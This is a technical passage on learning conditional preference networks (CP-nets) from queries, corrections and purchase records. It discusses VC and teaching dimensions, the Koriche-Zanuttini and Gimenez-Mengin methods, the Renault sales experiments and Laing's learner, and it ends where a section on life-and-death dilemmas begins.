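Each swap settles one row, so a learner that already knows the arrows can fill in the tables of any seven-variable network with up to two parents per variable from 23 well-chosen swaps. A questionnaire of 30 questions would therefore be long enough.

A learner gets much less from thirty random comparisons. Seven variables give 128 outcomes and 8,128 pairs of outcomes, of which only 448 are swaps, or 7 in every 127. Thirty random comparisons, the number each person answers in the Life Jacket survey of life-and-death dilemmas, would contain 1.65 swaps on average, and nearly one such questionnaire in five would contain none. Most of the other pairs differ in three or four variables, and an answer to one of those gives little information about any single row unless the learner requires the network to entail it. A learner that relied on swaps alone would need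 at least one for each of the seven variables, even if the network were separable, and getting them would take about 330 random comparisons on average. With ten variables, only about one random pair in a hundred is a swap.

So whoever writes the questionnaire has to include the swaps deliberately and decide beforehand which dependencies are plausible enough to test. But swaps alone can't show whether the person with the riches and the rain cares more about money or the weather, because a swap never sets one variable against another.

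### How much data a class of networks demands

Unlike the row count, the VC dimension does not assume that the learner knows the arrows. It is the size of the largest set of examples that a class of networks can shatter. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles calculated it in *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic CP-Nets* (2016), with swaps as the examples. Their figures for two-valued variables match the row counts: *n* for separable networks, 2^*n* − 1 for acyclic networks with no limit on parents, and a lower bound of (*n* − *k*)·2^*k* + 2^*k* − 1 for acyclic networks with a limit of *k* parents.

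The VC dimension is at least the number of rows in the largest network's tables. If we pick one swap for each row, the tables can be filled in to produce any pattern of answers, because the rows are independent.

To see why it can't exceed 2^*n* − 1, we can draw the outcomes as 2^*n* points and each swap as a line between two of them. Any 2^*n* of these lines must contain a closed loop. One possible pattern of answers makes each outcome on the loop better than the next, and the last better than the first. No consistent network can produce that pattern. The four swaps in the dinner example form such a loop.

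This second argument applies to any consistent network, even if its arrows form a cycle. Banning cycles doesn't lower the VC dimension, though it excludes the diner who likes her wine and main course to match. For variables with *m* values, the formulas become (*m* − 1)*n* for separable networks and *m*^*n* − 1 for unrestricted acyclic ones. With seven three-valued variables, these give 14 and 2,186.

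In PAC learning, the necessary number of random examples grows in proportion to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε, where *d* is the VC dimension. With seven two-valued variables, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 232 for separable networks and about 2,632 for acyclic networks with no limit on parents. The ratio is more informative than either figure because the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality. It implies that learning the unrestricted networks takes about eleven times as much data. The examples here are random *swaps*. Alanazi and colleagues say their results don't cover arbitrary pairs, and a learner that drew random pairs and kept only the swaps would keep about one pair in 18.

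#### Why simple networks are hard to establish

A teacher who knows the right network can choose examples that rule out every other network in the class. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is enough for the network that is hardest to teach. A learner that uses membership queries, which ask which of two given outcomes is better, needs at least this many queries in the worst case, because it can't choose its questions better than someone who already knows the answers.

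Separable networks are the hardest to teach, even though they have no arrows. Three swaps are enough to teach the dinner network. Two show that the order of the wines changes with the main course. The main course then can't depend on the wine, because that would create a cycle, so a single swap gives its order. Teaching that meat and red are *always* better takes all four swaps. With seven variables, 127 swaps are enough for a network with every possible arrow, but a separable network takes all 448.

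Two opposite answers about a variable are enough to prove that it has a parent, but proving that it has none requires checking every combination of the other variables' values. A learner that starts with no assumptions about how preferences depend on each other therefore needs many questions to establish that a person's tastes are simple.

Limiting the number of parents sharply reduces the teaching dimension. If no variable has more than one parent, it falls to 2*n*, or 14 for seven variables. If each variable has at most *k* parents, the teacher needs a set of situations in which any *k* of the other variables take all 2^*k* combinations of values. If the smallest such set has *U* members, the teaching dimension is at least *nU*, and at most *nU* plus the largest possible number of arrows. For seven variables with at most two parents each, *U* is 6 and there can be 11 arrows, so the teaching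 dimension is between 42 and 53. Most of the reduction depends on the limit on parents, which is an assumption about the person.

### Learning the arrows from mistakes

Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) describe an algorithm that learns the rows and arrows together. Besides membership queries, it uses equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a whole network and the user either accepts it or returns a comparison that the network gets wrong. For general acyclic networks, this comparison has to be a swap.

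Their example is Susan, whose household robot lays out her clothes for evening events. Six items vary, but only three matter to her. She prefers black to white for both the jacket and the trousers. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour, and a white shirt if they aren't. Each outfit that the robot lays out takes the place of an equivalence query. If Susan changes one item, the old and new outfits form a swap that the robot's network got wrong.

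The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty network and propose it.
2. If the user returns a swap that no row covers, add a row for the variable that changed. The row applies to the values that the variable's current parents have in this swap. Store the preferred outcome alongside the row.
3. If an existing row orders the swap the other way, that variable lacks a parent. Find the parent by membership queries, using the new outcome and the stored one.
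4. Add the arrow. Assign each row in that table to the value that the new parent has in the row's stored outcome.
5. Propose the revised network, and repeat until the user accepts.

Suppose the robot knows only that a black jacket is better than a white one. On the first evening, the white trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Susan changes the shirt for a red one. No row covers shirts yet, so the robot adds a row without parents, ranking red above white. On the second evening, the black trousers are in the wash, so the robot lays out the black jacket, the white trousers and the red shirt. This time Susan changes the red shirt for the white one, so the row for shirts can't be right on both evenings.

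Something that differed between the two evenings must have changed her preference. The robot tests a mixture of the two outfits rather than one item at a time. It asks whether she would prefer the red shirt with the coat, hat and jacket from the first evening and the trousers and shoes from the second. She wouldn't, so those three items from the first evening aren't enough to restore her earlier preference. The robot then swaps in the first evening's trousers as well, and now she prefers red. The two mixtures differ only in the trousers, so the trousers are a parent of the shirt. The robot now has one row for each colour of trousers. It still doesn't know that the jacket matters, and will find out only when it gets another outfit wrong.

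#### Why extra variables cost so little

Every rejection reveals a row or an arrow of the true network, so the user rejects at most *r* + *e* proposals before accepting one, where *r* is the number of rows in that network and *e* the number of arrows. Each arrow also requires a search for the parent among *n* variables. Each question in the search halves the remaining candidates, so the search takes at most log₂ *n* questions, rounded up.

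Susan's network has six rows and two arrows. The robot needs at most nine proposals and six membership queries. If it kept track of 1,000 variables instead of six, and Susan still cared about the same three, it would still need at most nine proposals, but up to 20 membership queries. Variables that don't matter to her never need a row; they only lengthen the searches. Koriche and Zanuttini have in mind recommender systems that describe products by thousands of variables, few of which affect any one customer.

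Real corrections often change more than one variable, so they are not swaps. For networks in which each variable has at most one parent, Koriche and Zanuttini give a second algorithm that accepts any pair of outcomes as a correction. In their example, Susan books the second flight on the robot's list instead of the first, and the two flights differ in ticket class and time of departure. For each of these two variables, the robot asks four questions to see whether it has a parent and three more to identify the parent, so the booking leads to 14 questions in total.

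#### Why corrections alone are not enough

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that a robot that learns only from corrections and never asks questions can fail badly, even when every correction is a swap.

Suppose a diner prefers white wine unless four particular circumstances out of fifteen all hold, in which case she prefers red. There are 1,365 possible sets of four. If the learner proposes that she always prefers white, she can object that she prefers red when all fifteen hold, which is true for every set and so rules out none. If the learner proposes a particular set of four, she can object that she prefers white when only those four hold, which rules out just that set. Broader guesses can rule out more sets at a time, but they need larger tables. Koriche and Zanuttini show that, as the number of variables grows, any proposed network of polynomial size can be met with an objection that rules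 out only a tiny share of the candidates, so no polynomial number of corrections is sure to be enough.

Membership queries get round this because the learner chooses the circumstances. By halving, it can find all four with at most 16 questions.

The proof assumes the least helpful corrections possible. A real diner would often give better ones, and might even name the circumstances that matter, but a program that only observes her choices can't count on such help. As a corollary, Koriche and Zanuttini show that a learner that predicts choices and revises its network after each mistake can't keep the number of mistakes within any polynomial bound.

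### Questions without corrections

Alanazi and colleagues instead use only membership queries. Suppose each variable has two values and at most one parent. To find the parent of wine, the learner asks whether the diner prefers red or white in two situations that differ in every other variable. Any parent must differ between the two situations, so if the answers agree, wine has no parent. If they disagree, the learner searches for the parent by halving, as Susan's robot does. Learning a whole network with *n* variables and *e* arrows takes about 2*n* + *e* log₂ *n* questions.

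If variables can have more parents, the learner starts with the larger set of situations that the teacher needed. Each time it finds a parent, it searches again if the answers still conflict. For seven two-valued variables, the formulas give the following figures.

| Most parents allowed | Rows, at most | Swaps to teach the hardest network | Questions asked, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
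| 1 | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | 23 | 42 to 53 | 75 |
| 6 | 127 | 448 | 448 |

With at most two parents per variable, finding the arrows can raise the number of questions from 23 to 75. A questionnaire of 30 fixed questions is too short for that, and it can't carry out the halving search, which has to choose each question based on the last answer.

Alanazi and colleagues call their algorithms near-optimal and show that Koriche and Zanuttini's is too. The term describes how the number of queries grows, and in small cases an algorithm may still use many more queries than the lower bound. The best general lower bound on membership and equivalence queries combined is about 0.415 times the VC dimension. For seven variables with at most two parents each, this shows only that every algorithm needs at least 10 queries in the worst case, while Koriche and Zanuttini's may use 68.

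Without corrections, a learner needs many questions when many variables are irrelevant. It has to ask about each variable at least once, because it has no other way to find out that a variable doesn't matter. With 1,000 variables, that means at least 1,000 questions, compared with Susan's nine proposals and 20 questions.

### Settling for an approximate network

Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (2013), dropped the goal of identifying the network exactly. Their algorithm questions a customer who wants to buy a guitar. It first asks about each feature on its own, for example whether she generally prefers red or gold. The answers give a separable network to start from.

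The algorithm then asks her to compare whole guitars. The two guitars differ in the variable under study and may differ in others, but in the version that worked better, they agree on every variable the algorithm has already settled. The algorithm uses 2-SAT to fit each variable's table to all the answers so far, trying small sets of parents first, up to a fixed limit. It accepts a table once a set number of relevant answers fit it. If no table fits, the variable keeps its initial order, so the algorithm always returns a network. It runs in polynomial time when the limit on parents is fixed.

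Guerin and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on simulated users. They generated random networks with up to five parents per variable, used those networks to answer the algorithm's questions, and averaged the results over 30 trials. They measured the share of pairs ranked by the original network that the learned network ranked the same way (agreement) or the opposite way (disagreement). In networks with about as many arrows as variables, ten answers per variable gave 94 per cent agreement and 4 per cent disagreement for six variables. For twelve variables, agreement was 65 per cent and disagreement 2 per cent, and the learned network left the remaining third unranked.

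More questions did not always help. When the required number of answers per variable rose from 10 to 20, agreement for the twelve-variable networks fell from 65 to 42 per cent. Guerin and colleagues suspect overfitting, but disagreement also fell, from 2 to 1 per cent, and all the lost agreement came from pairs that the learned network no longer ranked. Another possible explanation is that a table has to fit every stored answer, so each new answer can rule out the remaining candidate tables. If none is left, the variable falls back on its initial order without parents.

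The best results usually came with 8 to 14 answers per variable. For seven variables, 14 was the best of the settings from 6 to 14, with 89 per cent agreement. That takes at most 105 questions, including the seven general ones at the start. This is far fewer than 448 but more than the exact method needs if each variable has at most two parents.

The limit on parents mattered more than the number of questions. In seven-variable networks with as many arrows as a limit of five parents allows, agreement was 90 per cent when the learner had the same limit, 70 per cent when its limit was four and 25 per cent when its limit was one. Disagreement stayed between 2 and 4 per cent throughout, so a learner with too low a limit leaves more pairs unranked but seldom ranks them wrongly. Guerin and colleagues conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other variables, but they don't test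 this. If five is right, a seven-variable network can have up to 95 rows.

These scores are probably higher than real users would produce. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, and their preferences fitted an acyclic network exactly.

### Whether people can answer

All the counts so far give every question equal weight, but people find some questions harder to answer than others. The questions that are easiest for a learner to use may be hard for people to answer.

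The strongest case is for asking about swaps, which are pairs of alternatives that differ in one feature. Alanazi and colleagues point out that a customer may struggle to choose between two laptops when each has a good feature that the other lacks, but can easily choose between laptops that differ in one feature. Koriche and Zanuttini cite consumer research by Green and Srinivasan, who found that people can meaningfully compare alternatives only if they differ in very few attributes. Guerin and colleagues allow larger differences because real decisions often involve them. This is true of shopping, but it means asking customers to make the comparisons they find difficult.

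Equivalence queries are at the other extreme. To answer one, Susan would have to read every table and check what it implies for every pair of outfits. She might manage this with six rows, but hardly with 127. Alanazi and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect this of customers. In the only practical uses they know of, a program answers the queries, for example by verifying a guess about how another program behaves.

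Koriche and Zanuttini propose observing the user instead of asking questions, as Susan's robot does. This spares her the work of answering but gives weaker evidence. If Susan wears what the robot laid out, she has accepted one outfit and not the whole network. As long as the black jacket is always clean, the robot may never learn which shirt she wants with the white one. In the story she is also late and has no time to inspect every item, so she may go out in an outfit she doesn't much like. Both problems are tolerable if the robot only has to lay out acceptable clothes, but it shouldn't treat her silence as proof that the tables are right.

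Membership queries avoid this by asking directly about the missing case, but that case may be one that nobody ever meets. The learner builds its questions by mixing parts of different outcomes, and the algorithms don't check that the mixtures make sense. A halving search over flights may ask about a business-class seat on an airline that doesn't sell one. Suppose a shop stocks a random 20 of the 128 products that seven features allow. Only about ten of the 448 swaps would then be between two products it stocks. For the rest, the customer has to imagine at least one of the products, and her answer may not match what she would do if she saw it. The learner can't skip these questions, because the chain of swaps that ranks two real products may run through products that don't exist.

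General questions may also have no single true answer. If we ask the diner from the running example "In general, do you prefer red or white wine?", the true answer is that it depends on the main course. Guerin and colleagues' simulated user reports whichever value wins in more rows and picks at random if there is a tie, as there is here. A person would more likely answer for the meals she usually eats. That answer could predict her future choices better, but it measures something different from which value wins in more rows.

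People also skip questions, misread them, or have no preference between the options. If the diner may have no preference between two wines, then "no" to "is red better?" doesn't mean that white is better, so the learner also has to ask "is white better?" Alanazi and colleagues show that asking both questions at most doubles the number needed.

Learning takes more questions when some answers may be wrong. If a variable has few parents, each row of its table governs many swaps, so the learner can check an answer by changing one other variable at a time, asking again, and going with the majority. For seven variables with at most one parent each, this takes six checks for every question, and up to 192 questions instead of 32. It guarantees the right result only if no more than one of each six answers is wrong. With up to two parents per variable, the guarantee doesn't allow even one wrong answer,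 because two of the six answers may correctly differ from the rest. If a variable has six parents, each of its rows governs a single swap, so one wrong answer puts a false row in the table and no further question can reveal the error.

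## Learning from records of what people chose

A restaurant that keeps its bills has a long record of its customers' dinners, collected without asking them anything. But a bill shows only what a diner chose, not which meals she turned down or whether the dish she wanted had run out. In 2024 Gimenez and Mengin published a method for learning CP-nets from such records and tested it on a car maker's sales.

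### What a purchase reveals

Suppose the bills show these 100 dinners.

| Dinner | Number |
|---|---|
| Meat with red wine | 50 |
| Fish with white wine | 30 |
| Meat with white wine | 10 |
| Fish with red wine | 10 |

Gimenez and Mengin assume that the higher an outcome stands in a person's ranking, the more likely she is to end up with it. Advertising, a special offer or an empty shelf may keep her from her favourite on a given day, but over many purchases the outcomes she ranks higher should turn up more often. If a diner always got her favourite, only that meal would appear on her bills, and we could not learn from them how she ranks the other three.

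Laing makes a similar assumption in her 2020 thesis and spells out its conditions. Each outcome has a fixed probability of being chosen, every choice is independent of the others, and all outcomes are available every time. She says people sometimes choose something other than their favourite because of variables outside the model. For example, someone who generally prefers rock to country may put on country while studying. She also concedes that people don't always choose what they prefer. A person may prefer the more expensive of two sandwiches and still buy the cheaper one most days. A model that ranks the cheaper sandwich first will predict that person's purchases well, but a program that used it to order their lunch when somebody else was paying would pick the sandwich they like less.

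Accidents do little harm if they affect all outcomes alike, but more if they favour particular outcomes. Suppose a diner has the tastes of the dinner network. She always prefers meat to fish, and she prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. The kitchen runs out of meat on 40 of the 100 evenings. On the other 60 she orders meat, 50 times with red and 10 times with white. On those 40 she orders fish, 30 times with white and 10 times with red. Her bills match the table exactly. Fish-white appears three times as often as meat-white, although she would have chosen meat-white over fish-white on any evening. A standing discount on fish could have the same effect, and a longer record would not correct the error.

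Pooling choices from different buyers can also create a false dependency. The same 100 bills could come from 60 diners who always prefer meat and red, and 40 who always prefer fish and white. The first group might order 50 meat-red, 5 meat-white and 5 fish-red, and the second 30 fish-white, 5 meat-white and 5 fish-red. Nobody's taste in wine depends on the food, but in the pooled bills red mostly goes with meat and white with fish, so a learner will find a dependency between them.

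Records of choices are more useful when they include what was on offer. Laing describes a 2017 method by Siler in which each record lists the values that were fixed beforehand and the outcome that was best given those values. A restaurant bill marked "no meat tonight" is then evidence about which wine the diner prefers with fish, but not about whether they prefer fish to meat. Laing considers this format too restrictive because it requires the recorded choice to be the best one available, and because fixed values can't describe every selection a shop might have in stock.

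### Code length

The forward sweep completes a partly specified meal with the best remaining values. Gimenez and Mengin define the code of an outcome as the smallest set of fixed values from which the sweep returns that outcome. In the dinner network, the code of meat-red is empty. The code of fish-white is "fish", because the sweep then adds white wine, and the code of meat-white is "white". The code of fish-red contains both of its values.

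The code length is the number of values in the code, which equals the number of variables that do not take their preferred value given their parents. If a configurator recommends values one at a time, parents before children, the code length is the number of recommendations the customer has to overrule.

A network that fits the record well gives short codes to the outcomes people often choose. Gimenez and Mengin average the code length over the record and divide by the number of variables to get a score between 0 and 1. These are the scores for the 100 dinners.

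| Network | Meat-red (50) | Meat-white (10) | Fish-white (30) | Fish-red (10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine depends on main course | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Main course depends on wine | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Separable, meat and red preferred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the codes contain 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 values. Dividing this by 100 dinners and by two variables gives 0.30.

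A learner can't use this score to decide when to stop adding parents, because a larger table never makes the fit worse. Gimenez and Mengin therefore use the minimum description length principle, which favors the model with the shortest combined description of model and data. A dependency is then worth adding only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the network.

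The description of the network gives the number of variables and, for each variable, the number of its parents, which variables they are, and the best value in each row of its table. It leaves out the rest of each row's order because the sweep never uses it. Identifying a variable's *p* parents among *n* − 1 candidates takes log₂ C(*n* − 1, *p*) bits, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. Each row takes log₂ *v* bits if the variable has *v* values.

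The description of the data contains the code of every recorded outcome. For a code of length *c*, it lists *c* and then the *c* variables that depart from their preferred values, which take log₂ C(*n*, *c*) bits to identify. It then lists the actual values of those variables. For a variable with *v* possible values, this takes log₂(*v* − 1) bits, because the preferred value is already ruled out. A two-valued variable needs no bits for its actual value, because only one possibility remains.

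Gimenez and Mengin encode the counts with a standard code for whole numbers in which larger numbers take more bits. If zero gets the shortest codeword, the arrow from main course to wine adds 2 bits to the description of the network but shortens the description of the 100 dinners by about 5 bits, so the learner adds it. With 20 dinners in the same proportions, the arrow would save about 1 bit, and the learner would keep the separable network. The principle thus gives the learner a rule for telling a dependency from a few stray choices, and the learner adds arrows more readily as the evidence grows.

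### Finding the best network

Once the arrows are in place, the learner can fill the tables by counting. Among the 60 dinners with meat, red is more common than white, so red goes first in the row for meat. White goes first in the row for fish because it is more common among the 40 dinners with fish. Counting is much simpler than the 2-SAT step that comparisons require.

The arrows are harder to find. Each variable's share of the mean code length depends only on its parents, so given an order of the variables and a limit on the number of parents, the learner can choose the best parents for each variable separately. Without such an order, these separate choices may form a cycle. Gimenez and Mengin prove that finding the acyclic network with the lowest mean code length is NP-complete.

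They show that finding the best acyclic network is at least as hard as a known hard problem, deleting as few arrows as possible from a directed graph so that no cycle remains. They create a two-valued variable for every node and every arrow, and construct a set of purchases in which the variable for an arrow's end point is true whenever the variable for its starting point or for the arrow itself is true. The table for the end point fits these purchases perfectly if it has both other variables as parents. With only the arrow's variable as a parent, it fits slightly worse but can't contribute to a cycle, because that variable appears nowhere else. The best acyclic network therefore keeps as many of the original arrows as possible, and the arrows it leaves out are a solution to the deletion problem.

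Their own algorithm settles for a good network that may not be the best. It uses hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes the most helpful small change:

1. Start with any acyclic network, such as a separable one.
2. List every network that differs from it by one added, deleted or reversed arrow, and discard those with cycles.
3. Fill the changed tables by counting.
4. Move to the network with the shortest total description.
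5. Repeat until no such move shortens the description.

With 87 variables, there are 7,482 possible arrows to consider in the first step from a separable network. Like the local search over trees, hill climbing can get stuck at a network that no single change improves. To reduce this risk, Gimenez and Mengin keep a tabu list, which normally stops a search from undoing its recent moves.

#### How many purchases are enough

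Gimenez and Mengin also give a bound on the number of purchases needed. Suppose there are *n* variables with at most *d* values and at most *k* parents each. The following number of recorded choices is sufficient for the network with the lowest mean code length on the record to come within ε of the true network's score, with probability at least 1 − δ:

(2*d*^(2*k*) / ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + *k*(ln *d* + ln(*n* + 1)) + ln 2)

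The last line of the printed proof subtracts ln 2, but the line before it implies that ln 2 should be added, so the minus sign looks like a mistake. For seven two-valued variables with at most two parents each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 29,500 choices with the plus sign and about 25,100 with the minus sign.

The proof shows that 29,500 choices are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice. The proof allows for the worst possible source of data, and it adds up the chances of error for every possible set of parents as if the errors never overlapped. The sufficient number of choices grows slowly with the number of variables, to about 44,900 for 87 variables. Raising the limit on parents from two to three has a much greater effect, increasing the number for seven variables to about 154,000.

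The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. With seven variables, an ε of 0.1 allows the learned network's codes to average 0.7 values longer than the true network's. In the dinner example, 0.1 is the whole difference between the separable network and those with an arrow. The bound applies only to the best-scoring network, which hill climbing may not find.

### Which way the arrow points

The two networks with an arrow have the same score on the 100 dinners, and their total descriptions are equally long. But reversing the arrow changes the order of the meals. The network in which wine depends on the main course ranks meat-white above fish-white, while the other ranks fish-red above fish-white and puts meat-white last. When only white wine is left, the first network recommends meat and the second recommends fish. Since the networks are tied, the recommendation depends on how the program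 breaks ties.

The counts for individual meals don't show which network is better. Fish-white is more common than meat-white, which the first network gets wrong, and more common than fish-red, which the second gets wrong. Taken at face value, the bills look like those of the diner who likes her wine and main course to match, and no acyclic network can represent her preferences. Gimenez and Mengin's learner learns only acyclic networks, so it has to get one of the two comparisons wrong.

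A small change in the data can decide between the two networks. If two of the ten meat-white dinners had been fish-red, the network in which the main course depends on wine would score 0.29 and the other 0.31. The scores would differ only because red would then outnumber white by more than meat outnumbers fish, which could happen if the restaurant had a special offer on red on two evenings.

Other records do favour one direction. With 40 meat-red, 30 meat-white, 20 fish-white and 10 fish-red dinners, the network in which wine depends on the main course scores 0.35, and every network with the reverse arrow scores 0.40 or worse. These counts rank every pair of meals as the dinner network does. So if people chose better outcomes more often, and chose every outcome many times, the counts would reveal the order of every swap and hence the arrows. With dozens of variables, most outcomes never occur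 in the record, so the learner has to rely on totals over many different outcomes, which may not show the direction of an arrow.

Availability could produce the tie too. The bills fit a diner with the dinner network whose restaurant ran out of meat on 40 evenings and, equally well, a diner with the reverse arrow whose restaurant ran out of red wine on 40 evenings. The second diner had 50 meat-red and 10 fish-red dinners on the 60 evenings when red was available, and 30 fish-white and 10 meat-white dinners on the other 40. The bills alone can't distinguish the two diners, but a record of what had run out each evening would.

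Researchers who start from a Bayesian network face the same problem. A Bayesian network is also an acyclic graph with a table for each variable, but its tables contain probabilities instead of preferences. To convert one into a CP-net, a program puts the most probable value first in each row. In the 100 dinners, multiplying the share of meat by the share of red among meat dinners gives 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, the probability of meat-red. Multiplying the share of red by the share of meat among red dinners also gives 0.5. The two calculations agree for the other three meals too, so both directions reproduce the record perfectly, even though they mean different things as preferences.

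Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, combined purchase records with questions to users. They wanted a model of a group of users that a program could later adjust to one person. A probabilistic CP-net attaches probabilities to the preference orders in its tables, so it can represent a group in which most but not all people prefer red wine with meat. According to Gimenez and Mengin, Bigot and colleagues learn the dependencies from the purchase records, then ask users to compare pairs of outcomes to find the direction of those dependencies.

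In the dinner example, asking each diner about the four swaps would show whether there is a dependency and in which direction. It would also reveal the case in which the 60 and 40 diners have no dependency. A few questions can therefore provide information that no number of bills contains, as long as the diners in the record are still available to answer them.

### Car sales at Renault

Gimenez and Mengin tested their method on three sales histories from Renault. Each lists the cars of one model that the company sold over twelve months, with no information about the buyers. They learned from 80 per cent of the cars and used the rest to simulate customers configuring a car online.

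For each test car, the program went through the attributes in random order and recommended a value for each one, given the values already set. A recommendation counted as correct if it matched the car's actual value. After each recommendation, the program set the attribute to the actual value. Gimenez and Mengin repeated this with 100 random orders per car. The percentages below are the shares of correct recommendations.

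| | Small | Medium | Big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 48 | 44 | 87 |
| Cars sold | 27,088 | 14,786 | 17,715 |
| One CP-net, hill climbing | 84.71% | 87.16% | 91.14% |
| One CP-net, converted from a Bayesian network | 84.77% | 87.13% | 90.10% |
| One CP-net, converted and then improved by hill climbing | 85.41% | 87.27% | 90.80% |
| Three CP-nets, one per cluster | 88.43% | 88.91% | 92.78% |

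#### Splitting the buyers into groups

Few people buy cars often enough for a program to learn one person's tastes from this kind of record, so each network describes a group of buyers. To reduce the harm from pooling buyers' choices, Gimenez and Mengin sorted the cars into three clusters, counting two cars as similar if they differed in few attributes, and learned a CP-net for each cluster. They reasoned that buyers of similar cars probably have similar tastes. Clustering can also compensate for some of the preference orders that a single acyclic network can't express.

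In the dinner example, if the learner could tell the 60 meat-and-red diners from the 40 fish-and-white diners, a separable network for each group would improve the overall score from 0.30 to 0.10. A program that groups similar dinners can only approximate this split, because the bills don't record which group each diner belongs to. The gain on the Renault data was smaller, between 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points.

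With three networks, the program also has to choose which one to apply to a half-configured car. Picking one at random gave 63 to 75 per cent accuracy. Using the cluster whose centre was closest to the values set so far raised this to between 87 and 92 per cent. The best rule, used for the results in the table, completed the car with each network and picked the completion with the shortest code, meaning the one that required the fewest exceptions to its group's typical tastes.

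#### Accuracy and speed against other models

The Bayesian network was the most accurate of the learned models on the small and medium histories, where it came close to an upper bound Gimenez and Mengin calculated for any recommender. On the big history it did not finish within 72 hours. Finding the most probable completion of a partly specified car is NP-hard for a Bayesian network, whereas the forward sweep for a CP-net visits each variable once. The CP-nets always made a recommendation within 3 milliseconds, even with clusters, and the Bayesian network was up to about 100 times slower. Part of this difference is due to the library Gimenez and Mengin used, which offered only one exact method, though faster ones exist.

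They also compared CP-nets with lexicographic preference trees, which rank outcomes by their most important attribute first. *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples* (Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin, 2018) had presented a learner for such trees that is designed to rank the chosen items as high as possible. CP-nets were more accurate, with and without clusters. Gimenez and Mengin attribute this mainly to the trees' stronger assumption. They cite earlier experiments suggesting that lexicographic models, though good for one person, may be too restrictive for a group.

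#### What the accuracy measures

The method that converts a Bayesian network into a CP-net did almost as well as the direct method, and slightly better on the small history. Improving the converted network by hill climbing gave the best single network on two of the three histories, but plain hill climbing was better on the big one. Gimenez and Mengin found it notable that the results were so close, because the two approaches optimise scores with no obvious connection. However, both approaches fill the tables in nearly the same way, with the most frequent value first, so networks with the same arrows will usually have the same tables.

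Such small differences suggest that accuracy in this test is a poor guide to whether the arrows are right. The comparison also lacked a separable CP-net, so it doesn't show how much the arrows improved the recommendations. A dependency between two attributes may reflect Renault's product range rather than buyers' preferences. If the company offers leather seats only with the top trim, a learner will correctly predict leather for buyers of that trim, whether or not they like it.

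For a configurator this may not matter, since its job is to suggest a car the customer will accept and can buy. The results show that CP-nets can predict the purchases of groups of buyers quickly and fairly accurately. But nobody asked the buyers what they preferred, and the results don't establish that any of them has the preferences in the tables.

### The history of one user

Streaming services and games record each user's choices separately, so learning from these records doesn't require pooling different people's choices. In *Constructing CP-nets from Users Past Behaviors*, Khoshkangini, Pini and colleagues (2018) learned CP-nets from users' past behaviour without asking them anything. In a follow-up, *Constructing CP-Nets from Users Past Selection*, Khoshkangini, Pini and Rossi (2019) applied the approach to players' past selections in a gamified system, which uses elements of games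 to encourage participation.

According to Laing, the 2018 method picks a target variable to predict, such as the title of a film, and keeps only the other variables that are most informative about it. The most informative one goes at the top of the network, the target at the bottom, and the rest in between. Arrows between these layers can only point downwards. The method learns a Bayesian network over the middle layer and converts it into preference tables.

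This fixes the direction of some arrows by assumption, but Laing points out that the middle layer still has the problem with direction. She also objects to the choice of target. A film's title determines its genre and year, so it is unclear what it would mean to prefer one title to another with the genre and year held fixed. And since the record contains only films the user has seen, the network can't rank a new one.

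Her own learner treats *categories* as outcomes. A user rarely watches the same film many times but may often watch British crime series, a category with values for country, genre and format. The learner starts with a prior belief about how often the user chooses each category and updates it from the user's past choices. It then calculates the probability that each row of a table is right. For example, a row that puts red above white with meat is right if, in the long run, the user chooses meat with red more often than meat with white. A table's score is the probability that all its rows are right, and a network's score is the product of its tables' scores. Starting from a network without arrows, the program repeatedly adds or deletes whichever arrow improves the score most, until no change improves it by more than a small threshold.

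For the 100 dinners, the separable network scores about 0.96 and the network with an arrow from main course to wine scores about 0.98. The network with the reverse arrow also scores about 0.98, so this learner can't determine the direction of the arrow either.

A longer record would make Laing's learner worse in this example. With 1,000 dinners in the same proportions, red outnumbers white 600 to 400, and the probability that red is more common overall is practically 1. The separable network's score is then almost perfect, so no arrow can improve it by more than 0.005 per cent, the smallest threshold Laing tried. The learner would keep recommending red with fish, although people who ate fish chose white three times as often as red. The description-length score doesn't have this fault, because the description length that an arrow saves grows in proportion to the number of dinners.

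Laing tested her learner only on simulated users. She generated 100 random networks with five variables and 100 with ten, and drew 1,000 choices from each. The choice probabilities decreased in even steps down a ranking that fitted the network, so these users met her assumptions exactly. At its best, the learner ordered 87.5 per cent of swaps correctly with five variables and 73.0 per cent with ten, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The learned networks had few arrows, which fits the fault just described. With the most data and low thresholds, the program changed the arrows only 1.5 times on average for five variables and about 3.5 times for ten.

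Laing mainly wanted the learned network not to contradict the user's true ranking, and the results look much better by that measure. The networks were consistent with up to 96.8 per cent of the ranking for five variables and 98.8 per cent for ten. But much of this consistency comes from unranked pairs. The learned ten-variable networks entailed only 32.2 per cent of the comparisons that the true networks entailed, and left 66.0 per cent of them unranked.

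The search is also slow. A single run took about 39 seconds for five variables and 23.5 minutes for ten. Repeating the search from 30 starting networks took about 85 hours for ten variables and improved the results very little. Laing calls these times impractical for real applications, most of which are likely to have more than ten variables, and makes faster learning the main aim of her future work.

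## Learning priorities from life-and-death dilemmas

A life-and-death dilemma usually sets one consideration against another. Suppose a single life jacket can go to a healthy man of 52 or to a sick girl of 12. If someone favours both the young and the healthy, we can predict their choice only if we know which preference is stronger. A CP-net leaves most such pairs unranked, so researchers who study these dilemmas have mostly used models that also record which consideration matters more. Some of these models rank the features, and others give each feature a numerical weight.

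### Ranking the features

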